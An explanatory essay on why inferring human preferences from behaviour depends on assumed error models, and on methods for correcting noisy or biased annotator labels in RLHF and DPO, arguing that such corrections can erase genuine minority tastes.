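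The last step is a conjecture, because proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, which the modeller lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring, in which the digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a reasonable planner would have to include the sizes of such effects for every bias. It would also have to include judgements about what is irrational, which aren't in the behaviour, since they differ between cultures and even for the same person on different occasions.

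This conjecture could be wrong, because the shortest description of a person's behaviour may include their real wants and biases, much as the shortest description of the planets' paths includes the law of gravity. The degenerate explanations would then contain the real one plus some extra description. Simplicity rules usually halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits would make the real explanation about a thousand times as likely as a degenerate one.

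But even this would not rule out the opposite explanation. If a planner p and reward function R fit someone's choices, then so do −p and −R, where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel. Both explanations are about equally long, and the proof doesn't establish which is shorter. So we can't reliably use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants fruit and usually gets it from someone who hates fruit and usually fails to avoid it.

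Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. The degenerate explanations are still close to the simplest when the measure counts the program's running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner, or only the reward function, doesn't exclude them either, because each has at least one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude these three, but not mixtures of them, such as an explanation in which a customer is indifferent on some days and greedy on others.

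### What the ways out assume about values

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, not that it is hopeless. These assumptions concern what people want or what counts as acting rationally, and observation alone can't supply them.

**Shared human assumptions.** People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour, and a modeller could use the same ones. The modeller would then be assuming that the common view of what counts as a mistake is correct for this individual. These assumptions easily rule out the possibility that a customer hates everything they eat. They help less with temptation, where onlookers disagree, as they did about the walks to the café and the donut shop.

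**Evidence other than choices.** Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand beats anything he could hold except four tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win the money and think that, given the odds, Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think his confidence suggests he has the tens. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose.

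But this works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and someone has to decide what in a human brain would correspond to such a label. The modeller also assumes that the goal they find is the one that matters, rather than, say, a habit or a passing urge. Asking Alice raises the same difficulty because what she says is also behaviour, and the anti-greedy customer might claim to love every dessert they hate.

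**Limits on plausible planners.** The modeller can consider only planners that are close to rational or have a few known biases, as in methods that fit biases and preferences together. This favours utility functions under which people are doing fairly well by their own standards. It excludes degenerate explanations in which people act blindly or seek out what they hate, but a failing that most people share will tend to look like a preference. It also doesn't distinguish temptation from forgetting, since both are plausible.

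Some assumptions used to infer preferences are less realistic than they look. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes "rational expectations", which economists use to identify preferences, as a strong assumption. It requires people's beliefs to match the true probabilities, so using it would lead to wrong conclusions about anyone who walks to a shop without knowing that it is closed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that even the logit formula assumes that people know the exact value of every option before choosing imperfectly between them. A more ambitious proposal treats biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly aren't.

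### When a small modelling error does a lot of damage

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer to how accurate a modeller's assumptions must be. They compare the person's real choice probabilities with the assumed ones using the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two are identical and grows when the person often does things that the assumed model makes unlikely.

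The pessimistic result concerns choices along a continuous scale. For any data and any divergence above zero, however small, there is a way of choosing that stays within that divergence of the assumed model, makes the observed choices the most likely ones, and still leads to a huge error in the inferred reward. (The squared error is more than half of the largest possible.)

To put their example in terms of dessert, suppose a customer chooses what share of the plate is cake. They want almost pure fruit, but have a compulsion to take a plate that is all cake, and they take it. A modeller who assumes logit choice infers that they love cake. The compulsion is extremely strong but covers such a tiny range of plates that it hardly affects the customer's behaviour overall. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the observed choices.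 Observing more lunches would probably expose the bias, since the customer would rarely take that plate again.

The optimistic result is a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average is over the situations the person encounters, and c is larger when choices respond more sharply to changes in the reward. Reducing the divergence to a quarter does the same to the limit on the squared error, which halves the limit on the typical error.

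This requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an option becomes less popular as some reward rises, it must not become popular again as that reward rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition. In their example, going up is best when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

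They also derived limits for particular biases, although these can be very loose. For example, suppose a person has two possible actions and rewards of at most 1, and a reward loses 20% of its value to them with each step of delay, while the modeller assumes 10%. The formula limits the divergence to 20, which would allow for a person who always takes an action that the model gives a probability of about two in a billion.

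### The test with human players

Hong and colleagues first simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip off course, or who cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily as the assumed model of people's choices diverged from how the simulated people actually chose.

The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The modeller had to infer where the pad was from how people flew. Players tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a modeller who assumed skilled flying would put the pad in the wrong place. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. The estimate of the pad's position improved as they moved the assumed model from near-perfect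 flying towards the imitation.

The researchers knew where the pad was, so they could check the result. But they improved the model by mixing in more and more of the right answer, so the test doesn't show what happens when a modeller who doesn't know the right answer corrects for the wrong bias. Nobody disputed what the players wanted, either. Hong and colleagues deliberately assume that the data point to a single reward function, which leaves out the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

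In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise that assumption because it fails in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward functions. A function that gives fruit 0.01 and cake 0 is very close to one that gives fruit 0 and cake 0.01, but the two rank the desserts in opposite orders.

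### Which mistakes an error model tolerates

The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows exactly when a wrong error model still leads to the right answer, given unlimited data.

| Assumed error model | What the modeller wants to learn | What can be wrong with the model |
|---|---|---|
| The person always does what is best | The best course of action | Nothing |
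| Logit choice | The best course of action | Anything, as long as the person does the best thing most often in every situation and never entirely avoids the others |
| Logit choice | The ranking of all courses of action | Only the value of β |

This supports the common practice of using the logit formula even though nobody follows it exactly. But the condition for learning the best action fails in the canteen. If the customer prefers cake, they don't take it most often when it is out of sight, and if they prefer fruit, they don't take it most often when the cake is in sight. The tolerance for a wrong β also requires β to be the same in every situation, so it doesn't cover someone who chooses carefully at home and carelessly in a queue.

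Skalse and Abate found in 2024 that an almost correct assumption about how people discount the future does not guarantee almost correct conclusions about what they want. In 2022, they had supposed that it would. For example, a scheme might take $900 from people now and give them $1,000 next year. Someone who values next year's money at 0.9 of today's gains nothing from it, while someone who values it at 0.901 gains $1. If the第二 person dislikes the paperwork as much as losing 50 cents, they still sign up, and a modeller who assumes 0.9 concludes that they like paperwork. With larger sums, an even smaller difference in discounting has the same effect. Wrong assumptions about what happens after each action can cause similar errors.

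This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that small errors about discounting do limited harm, but the two analyses allow different utility functions. Skalse and Abate include functions with large gains and losses that nearly cancel out, while Hong and colleagues' conditions can exclude them. A modeller who has good reason to rule out such functions may therefore regain a guarantee, but only if the person's real utility function isn't one of them.

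Skalse and Abate also proved that no error model with smoothly varying choice probabilities, including the logit formula, is safe against small changes in behaviour. The problem arises when people are nearly indifferent. For example, someone who takes fruit 50.1% of the time and someone who takes it 49.9% of the time act almost identically but have opposite rankings. Skalse and Abate's measure counts mistaking one ranking for the other as the largest possible error, although a person who barely cares would lose very little from it. They acknowledge that their measure is strict and that weaker guarantees may be possible with other measures.

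### The standard model against the right one

Chan and colleagues used their simulated people to test how much a wrong error model matters. An observer who applied the logit formula with β = 10 to people with systematic biases did far worse than one who knew the bias. This gap was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality when the observer had the right model.

Suppose a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer using the logit model wrongly infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one. More observations of this kind make the observer more confident without making the inference more accurate.

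A roughly right model still often did well. In many cases an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength beat the logit formula, and so did one who confused two forms of short-sightedness, caring less and less about later rewards and ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps. This fits the optimistic result of Hong and colleagues. But the people in these tests were all simulated, and a modeller deciding whether a choice reflects temptation or forgetting has to get the type of bias right, not just its strength.

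### Options the person never considered

An error model also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

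Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrates a route across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot that may be wrong about which routes the person considered. They measured the robot's extra loss compared with a robot that knew which routes the person considered. When the best route was in both the person's set and the robot's assumed set, the average extra loss was close to zero (between −0.04 and 0.04). When the person had overlooked the best route, the average was 0.23 if the robot's set contained every route the person had considered, and 2.06 if it left some out. In the worst cases, the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. Each average comes from only 24 cases, and a few extreme ones account for much of the 2.06 average.

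The researchers suggest assuming, when in doubt, that the person considered more options, because the robot's assumed set is then more likely to contain something worse than what they chose. This doesn't help with the forgotten cake, because if the customer thought only of fruit, adding cake to the assumed set leads the modeller to infer that they like fruit better.

### A worked case: how often does the customer forget the cake?

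In the original canteen data, the customer took cake at 10 of the 50 lunches where it was out of sight. If they think of it on a fraction q of those days and never take it on the others, then they take it on a share 0.20/q of the days they think of it. The logit formula converts this share into a gap in utility.

| Assumed q | Share of cake when they think of it | β × (utility of fruit − utility of cake) | Ranked first |
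|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.386 | Fruit |
| 1/2 | 40% | 0.405 | Fruit |
| 2/5 | 50% | 0 | Neither |
| 1/3 | 60% | −0.405 | Cake |
| 1/4 | 80% | −1.386 | Cake |

Changing q from one half to one third reverses the ranking, and we can't tell from these 50 lunches which value is right. The value of q at which the ranking reverses is also uncertain. With so few lunches, the customer's long-run rate of choosing cake could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%, so the reversal could happen anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.66.

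The lunches with cake in sight don't settle what the customer prefers, because two models fit them equally well. The customer took cake at 60% of these lunches. If seeing the cake only reminds them of it, q must be one third and they prefer cake. But they might instead really want cake on 20% of days and, when they see it, give in to temptation on half of the others, which also gives 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 60%.

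### Checks a modeller can run

The most useful check is to refit the data under rival error models and report which conclusions change. It also helps to work out what each model predicts for a situation that hasn't occurred yet. The table below does this for a customer who orders in the morning from a written menu, which reminds them that there is cake but doesn't show it.

| Error model | Ranked first | Predicted share of cake from the morning menu |
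|---|---|---|
| Random error only, ignoring where the cake is | Fruit | 40% |
| Forgets cake when it is out of sight | Cake | 60% |
| Gives in to the sight of cake | Fruit | 20% |
| Enjoys cake more after seeing it | Depends on whether it is in sight | 20% |

All the models except the first predict that the customer takes more cake when it is displayed. A modeller can report that effect with some confidence, but whether the customer prefers fruit depends on the model. The morning menu could provide evidence for or against forgetting, if the time of day has no effect of its own. It can't distinguish temptation from a real change in appetite, because those two models predict the same choices. They differ on whether customers get what they want when they satisfy a desire created by seeing the cake, which is a question about values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*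 reports a similar division in economics, where some predictions about behaviour and welfare hold under every utility function that fits the data, and others depend on the modeller's assumptions.

A modeller can also do the following:

- *Look for the tipping point.* Vary each assumption until the ranking changes, as with q above, and ask whether the value at which it changes is plausible.
- *Test the method on invented people.* Simulate customers with known preferences and each of the plausible biases, and see whether the method recovers what they want. If it does worse than the starting probabilities, it shouldn't be used on real customers with that bias.
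- *Watch for choices that should hardly ever happen.* Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot return to some safe default when a person picks something outside the set it had assumed, because such a choice proves the assumption wrong.
- *Find out which options people noticed*, for instance by asking them after lunch which desserts were available.

If several utility functions fit the data, the modeller can keep them all and choose the action that does best under the least favourable of them, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The result depends on which functions the modeller includes in the set. If the set contains every function that fits the data under some planner, then by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem it contains every utility function, so the worst case for any dessert is that the customer hates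 it.

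## Correcting the human judgements that train AI models

Developers who train AI models on human judgements face the canteen modeller's problem, but with far more data, from many different people. *Annotators* compare pairs of answers and record which is better. Some of these records, called *labels*, are slips, some reflect a bias that most people share, and some are sincere judgements by people with unusual tastes. Researchers have proposed many methods for correcting labels. Most work well against errors that the researchers added themselves, but they are much less reliable at telling a mistake from a minority taste.

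### From pairwise judgements to a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe its steps:

1. Annotators see a prompt and two answers, and pick the better answer.
2. Developers train a reward model to score answers. They use the logit formula, usually with β fixed at 1, and adjust the scores to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible.
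3. They train the AI model to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In the second step, each label adds a *loss*, and training makes the total loss as small as possible:

L = −ln(P), where P is the probability that the logit formula gives to the annotator's choice

Suppose answer A scores 2 points more than answer B. Under the formula, a label for A has a probability of 88% and a loss of 0.13, while a label for B has a probability of 12% and a loss of 2.13. The label for B also changes the scores about seven times as much as the label for A, so a few wrong labels can cancel out many correct ones.

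Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the last two steps and needs no separate reward model. An answer's score depends on how much more likely the model being trained is to give that answer than the original model was. The loss has the same form, so the same corrections apply.

### One error rate for all labels

In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed *robust DPO*, which assumes that every label has the same probability, ε, of being the reverse of what the annotator really preferred. It replaces the usual loss with

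corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × L(label as recorded) − ε × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

With an error rate of 10%, this is 1.125 × L(label as recorded) − 0.125 × L(label reversed).

To see why it works, suppose 100 annotators all think A is better than B, but 10 of them click the wrong button. L(A) is the loss from a label for A, and L(B) is the loss from a label for B.

- The 90 labels for A contribute 90 × (1.125 × L(A) − 0.125 × L(B)), which is 101.25 × L(A) − 11.25 × L(B).
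- The 10 labels for B contribute 10 × (1.125 × L(B) − 0.125 × L(A)), which is 11.25 × L(B) − 1.25 × L(A).

The L(B) terms cancel and leave 100 × L(A), which equals the loss from 100 correct labels. The developer only needs to know how many labels are wrong, not which ones.

But you can't tell from the labels alone how many are wrong. If a share s of annotators picked A and the error rate is ε, the correction implies that a share (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε) really prefer A. Suppose 72 out of 100 picked A. With an error rate of 10%, the share who really prefer A is 77.5%. With an error rate of 28%, it is 100%, so everyone who picked B did so by mistake. Both rates fit the labels perfectly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, acknowledge that error rates generally can't be identified from noisy labels alone.

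### A separate error rate for each label

Assuming a single error rate for all comparisons is also unrealistic, because some are much easier than others. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one answer changes the time to 2 PM. A label in favour of that answer is probably a mistake. Annotators will disagree more about two answers that both do what the user asked.

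Xu and colleagues predict the error rate for each comparison from the length of the answers, how unpredictable their wording is to the model, and how far apart the model scores them. Long or convoluted answers are harder to judge, so annotators may well make more mistakes with them.

Xu and colleagues' method also handles surprising labels differently from robust DPO. If the model assigns a label a probability of only 5%, ordinary DPO gives that label a weight of 0.95 when updating the scores. Robust DPO with an error rate of 10% raises the weight to 1.075, but it also raises the weights of the other labels and relies on them to outweigh the surprising one. Xu and colleagues' method lowers the weight to 0.27. If the estimated error rate for a label exceeds 50%, their method trains the model on the opposite label. This protects the model against slips, but it also reduces the influence of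 anyone whose judgement the model predicts poorly.

*CleanRM* corrects ratings of single answers as good or bad, using a small set of trusted ratings. A developer might get these from experts or by asking several annotators about the same item. A program estimates how likely the annotator was to reverse each rating and uses the estimates to undo the expected errors. It then adjusts the estimates until the corrected ratings resemble the trusted ones for similar answers.

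To test this, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the ratings clean and reversed some of the rest. They then measured how much of the variation in the correct ratings the reward model could explain. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than giving every answer the average rating. On HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, the model scored −0.187 without correction, 0.100 with a single error rate for all items and 0.343 with a separate rate for each item. They treated the original ratings as correct, so the test shows that the method can correct a known kind of error, but not that the original ratings reflected what people wanted.

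### Better results without finding the errors

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) estimate a reliability weight for each label during training. A label with a weight of 1 counts in full, one with ½ has no effect, and one with 0 counts as the opposite label. Labels that match the model's prediction keep a weight of 1. The more strongly the prediction contradicts a label, the lower the label's weight.

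Luo and colleagues reversed up to 30% of about 20,000 labels at random and trained a small language model on them. A separate reward model then compared its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels with ordinary DPO. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won, so 50 means that the two models did equally well.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO, given the true error rate | PLC-DPO | Reliability weights |
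|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | – | 53.8 | 52.8 |
| 10% | 45.9 | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.4 |
| 20% | 41.7 | 46.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| 30% | 34.5 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 55.1 |

Reliability weights did much better than robust DPO, although only robust DPO received the true error rate. They did so even though they missed about 70% of the labels the researchers had reversed and flagged 11–13% of the others. Depending on the error rate, only 24–50% of the flagged labels had been reversed.

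PLC-DPO, another recent method, won about as often but spread its corrections evenly over reversed and unreversed labels. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when the researchers hadn't reversed any labels. Some of the original labels may have been wrong too, which would make the flags look less accurate than they were. Even so, a developer can't infer from better answers that a correction method has identified human mistakes.

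### Dropping the outliers

Other methods remove suspicious labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, propose SelectiveRM, which looks for labels that differ from those of similar answers. It matches labels with the reward model's predictions and gives each match a mismatch score, which is higher when the two answers differ in meaning and when the label differs from the prediction. The method leaves the labels with the highest scores unmatched and excludes them from training.

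To decide how many labels to drop, the researchers need an estimate of how many are wrong. They report these figures for five widely used datasets:

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and AI | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
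| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab, a program that compares each label with the prediction of a fitted model and flags labels that clash with it, flagged nearly half of the judgements in the last row. These judgements aren't necessarily mistakes, but in their appendix Pan and colleagues use the flagged share as the error rate. They name Cleanlab there but don't say which model they fitted, and they don't report having people check the flagged labels.

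A flag therefore means that a label disagrees with a model. The annotator may have made a mistake, but the model may also be bad at predicting preferences, or the annotator may want something that most others don't. A model that had learned nothing would disagree with about half of the labels in any two-way choice, so a figure close to 48% could be due to the model as much as to the annotators. If random mistakes had reversed 47.77% of the labels, the labels would contain almost no information. Robust DPO would have to multiply the loss from each recorded label by 11.7 and subtract 10.7 times the loss from its reverse.

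Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM only on the three datasets with few flagged labels, and they took the low figures as evidence that the original labels were reliable. After they reversed 20% of the labels, SelectiveRM cut the average squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. Their tests therefore don't show whether it can pick out the wrong labels in HH-RLHF or SHP, where the estimates are highest.

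The method also assumes that the consensus is right, which makes sense for random error but not for systematic bias. If most annotators favour long answers without reading them, the few careful readers' labels are the outliers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail when errors resemble a genuine pattern.

### Lowering β where an AI judge suspects bias

Tiffany Horter and colleagues tackle systematic bias in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Instead of one rationality parameter for all annotators, they give each label its own:

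β = 1/(1 + e^(−k × (θ − D)))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, which makes β work almost like a switch. When D is 0.20, β is 0.998 and the label counts almost fully. When D is 0.60, β is 0.002 and the label has almost no effect.

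The Linda problem is a typical question of this kind. Annotators read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice, then decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

The main experiment used a dataset with about 30 types of bias. The researchers kept only the least biased and most biased answers to each question. They simulated human judgements, with three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and tested that model on 2,900 new questions.

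The language model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Training with a fixed β instead lowered this to about 1.7%. Changing the fixed value made no real difference, because it affects all labels equally and so doesn't change which answer has more of them. Accuracy fell far below the 25% of labels that favoured the correct answer because, once the biased answer has the higher score, training rewards the language model for giving it every time, not 75% of the time.

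When the reward model can fit each question separately and there are three biased labels for each correct one, the correct answer gets the higher score only if its β is more than three times that of the biased answer. If the judge puts D at 0.35 for the correct answer and 0.45 for the biased one, their β values are 0.82 and 0.18, a ratio of about 4.5. The correct answer therefore scores higher at three to one but not at five to one, where accuracy in the experiment dropped to 53.5%.

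### Why the questions needed right answers

These results depend on questions with known answers. Horter and colleagues used the answers to construct the labels and to find the values of k and θ that best separated correct choices from biased ones. They also checked the judge on 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias. Where it tended to label the correct answer as the biased one, they reversed its scores.

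The simulated labels gave no information about which answer was right, because every question had the same three-to-one split in favour of the biased answer. Everything the reward model learned about individual questions came from the judge. Labels from real annotators, who find some questions easier than others, would contribute more. But this experiment shows that a good judge can override bad labels, and a developer with such a judge might not need the labels at all.

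The judge's accuracy also determined where the method helped. For the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy improved by at most one point. Horter and colleagues point out that even a useless judge did not make the results worse. But with a fixed β, the language model was already wrong about 98% of the time, so the results could hardly have got worse. A bad judge could do more harm where most of the labels are right.

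In a smaller test, the researchers compared judging the annotator's answer with judging only whether the question invites a biased response. Accuracy was 54.6% when the judge considered the answer and 9.4% when it considered only the question. The answer matters because a person who avoids the bias should keep their full weight, and the question alone doesn't show who avoided it. But two people who answer the same question differently can then get very different weights, depending on which of them the judge agrees with. This is fine for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but if the question is which of two condolence letters is kinder, the judge is replacing the annotators' taste with its own.

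Horter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI model risks paternalism when it decides what is true despite what people explicitly said. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This is a good reply for errors in probability or logic, but it doesn't justify extending the method to any judgement that an AI model considers biased.

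### How a correction can erase real tastes

Image generation is a harder case because so much depends on taste. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, present Adaptive-DPO, a method that reduces the influence of labels that differ from the majority's. They recognise that these labels reflect annotators' errors as well as "valid but niche preferences", and they suppress both.

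One example from Zhang and colleagues is a pair of pictures for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". The dataset's annotator preferred the picture on the right. When Zhang and colleagues asked 25 people, 18 preferred the one on the left and 7 agreed with the annotator. The researchers describe this as a difference in taste, but a method that down-weights minority labels would still treat the annotator's choice as a problem.

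Adaptive-DPO calculates a score, u, for each label. The score is how strongly the predictions of several saved versions of the model contradict the label, multiplied by how much those predictions vary. In the experiments with the smaller of two image models, the label gets a weight of 1/(1 + 10u), so a score of 0.1 halves its influence. Zhang and colleagues call the two parts "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are versions of the model. The method doesn't use repeat judgements from people or compare one person's labels with another's, so it can't distinguish a careless choice from an unusual one.

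Errors can damage training. When the researchers reversed 20% of the labels at random, ordinary training lost about half of its benefit, as measured by a program called ImageReward. Adaptive-DPO also did better than ordinary training on the original labels, raising the ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.43. However, ImageReward and the other programs that scored the pictures were trained on people's ratings, so they tend to give higher scores to pictures that most people like. A method that suppresses minority tastes could therefore score well even if the 7 people in the example liked its pictures less.

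The share of minority labels that are errors depends on how much people disagree. Suppose annotators accidentally reverse 10% of their labels, whichever answer they prefer.

| People who prefer A | Labels for B that are slips | Labels for B that are sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 8% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 72% | 22% | 78% |
| 60% | 14% | 86% |

If nearly everyone prefers A, dropping the labels for B removes mostly errors. But with the 72% majority that Zhang and colleagues found, it removes more than three sincere judgements for every error.

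A better algorithm can't solve this problem if it has only one label for each comparison. Luo and colleagues prove that even someone who knew exactly how popular each answer was would sometimes misjudge whether a label had been reversed. If the prior chance of a reversal is 50%, the lowest possible error rate is 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the difference between the two answers' scores. This equals the share of people who prefer the less popular answer, so it is 1% when 99% of people agree, 28% when 72% agree and 50% when opinion is evenly divided.

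A difference in values can also be treated as an error. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues give an example with two suitable answers, one practical and the other more comforting. They say that neither quality is always more important, yet they define the "true preference" as the practical answer, so annotators who value empathy more depart from it. If a developer defines the true preference this way, even a mathematically perfect correction will train the model to be less comforting than those annotators wanted.

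### Disagreement as information

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that much disagreement among annotators reflects different but valid points of view. Malaysians might reasonably date their country's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. An annotator who chooses the less common date hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

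To measure how often this happens, the researchers had 20 Malaysians judge AI models' answers to 107 prompts on topics where cultural, religious or regional background might matter. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers and marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two of the answers were each acceptable to two or more participants. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. Answers shown in one of the three positions were the single winner for just 14 prompts, but a majority accepted them for 73.

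The 79% figure shows that people often accept more than one answer, but it is weaker evidence that they belong to groups with distinct points of view. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If each rating had been random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers that a majority accepted. The participants' written reasons, which often appealed to local or practical considerations, are better evidence of distinct viewpoints.

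A person can accept two answers and still prefer one of them. A reward model can give both answers high scores, but the training that follows may still teach the AI model to give only the higher-scoring one, as it did in Horter and colleagues' experiment.

Chua and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported keeping the privileges of the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% preferred equal treatment. A reward model without information about the respondents might treat these answers as almost random. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment, a difference that random mistakes would not produce.

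### When to correct and when to keep the disagreement

Leaving human judgements uncorrected is also a choice, and it lets every slip and shared bias influence the model. In Horter and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on judgements that favoured the wrong answer three to one was almost always wrong. Mistakes can also make a model more dangerous. In one of the *CleanRM* tests, Pan and colleagues trained a reward model on partly reversed safety ratings and used it to train a language model. On prompts designed to provoke toxic answers, the language model's safety score was 0.287 out of 1 without correction and 0.515 with it. Correcting an annotator's accidental approval of bomb-making instructions doesn't override anyone's legitimate taste.

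A developer who removes minority labels can't easily undo the damage later. The reward model no longer reflects the preferences behind those labels, and the usual tests may not reveal the loss if they are also scored by majority taste. The people affected will be those who disagree with most annotators, and they could be most of the users if the annotators come mainly from one country or profession.

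Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest using the type of task to decide whether disagreement between annotators is noise. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one correct result, so disagreement there is noise. Recognising what is in a photograph usually has a clear answer too, but some pictures are ambiguous. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on people's beliefs and experience, so the developer should record how the answers are distributed rather than look for a single correct one. Kraus and Kroll add that people also make careless mistakes in subjective tasks, so not all disagreement there is meaningful.

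Many comparisons mix these types. An annotator may have to choose between a friendly answer with a factual error and a correct answer that sounds cold. The developer can reasonably check the fact and leave the judgement about tone alone. If the annotator didn't notice the error, they can choose again once they know about it. If they noticed it and still prefer the friendly answer, their choice shows something about how they weigh warmth against accuracy, though there may be other reasons not to train a model to give false information.

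### Telling errors from disagreement

The simplest way to tell whether annotators disagree by mistake or because their preferences differ is to ask the same annotators again. Suppose 72 out of 100 annotators chose A over B. If they all prefer A but choose B by mistake 28% of the time, about 40% will change their answer when they judge the pair a second time (2 × 0.28 × 0.72). If 28 of them prefer B and nobody makes mistakes, none will. The original labels are the same in both cases, but a few dozen repeated questions are enough to tell which explanation is right.

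The answers also provide an error rate to use in robust DPO. If 18% of annotators contradict themselves, the error rate is about 10%, because 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18. The share who really prefer A is then 77.5%, and most of the labels for B reflect real preferences. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally common for all annotators. Estimating separate rates for easy and difficult comparisons would be safer.

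Repeating the question has its limits. Annotators may remember their first answer, so the developer should wait a while and swap the order of the two options. Someone who doesn't care which answer wins may contradict themselves without making a mistake either time. A person who falls for the Linda problem will probably do so again, so consistency doesn't rule out systematic bias. For this reason, other checks are useful as well:

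- *Let annotators say that both answers are good, that neither is, or that they have no preference.* Otherwise some labels will come from people who, as Ghafouri and colleagues warn, have no preference at all.
- *Ask several people about the same pair, and record relevant facts about them.* If disagreement follows region, language or profession, as in the Malaysian survey, it is unlikely to be carelessness. The absence of such a pattern proves less, because tastes can vary within any group.
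- *Show annotators the evidence when a claim can be checked.* A person who changes their choice after learning that an answer contains a false date was probably mistaken about the facts. To check for deference, the developer should do the same with some labels that raised no suspicion.
- *Have people review a random sample of flagged and unflagged labels.* The reviewers shouldn't know which are which. If they find as many errors among the unflagged labels, the flags are useless, however much the model's test scores improve.
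- *Test the trained model on people with minority tastes.* For the cat-girl pictures, the developer could ask the 7 people as well as the 18 whether the new pictures are better. An average over all 25 could rise even if the 7 were worse off.

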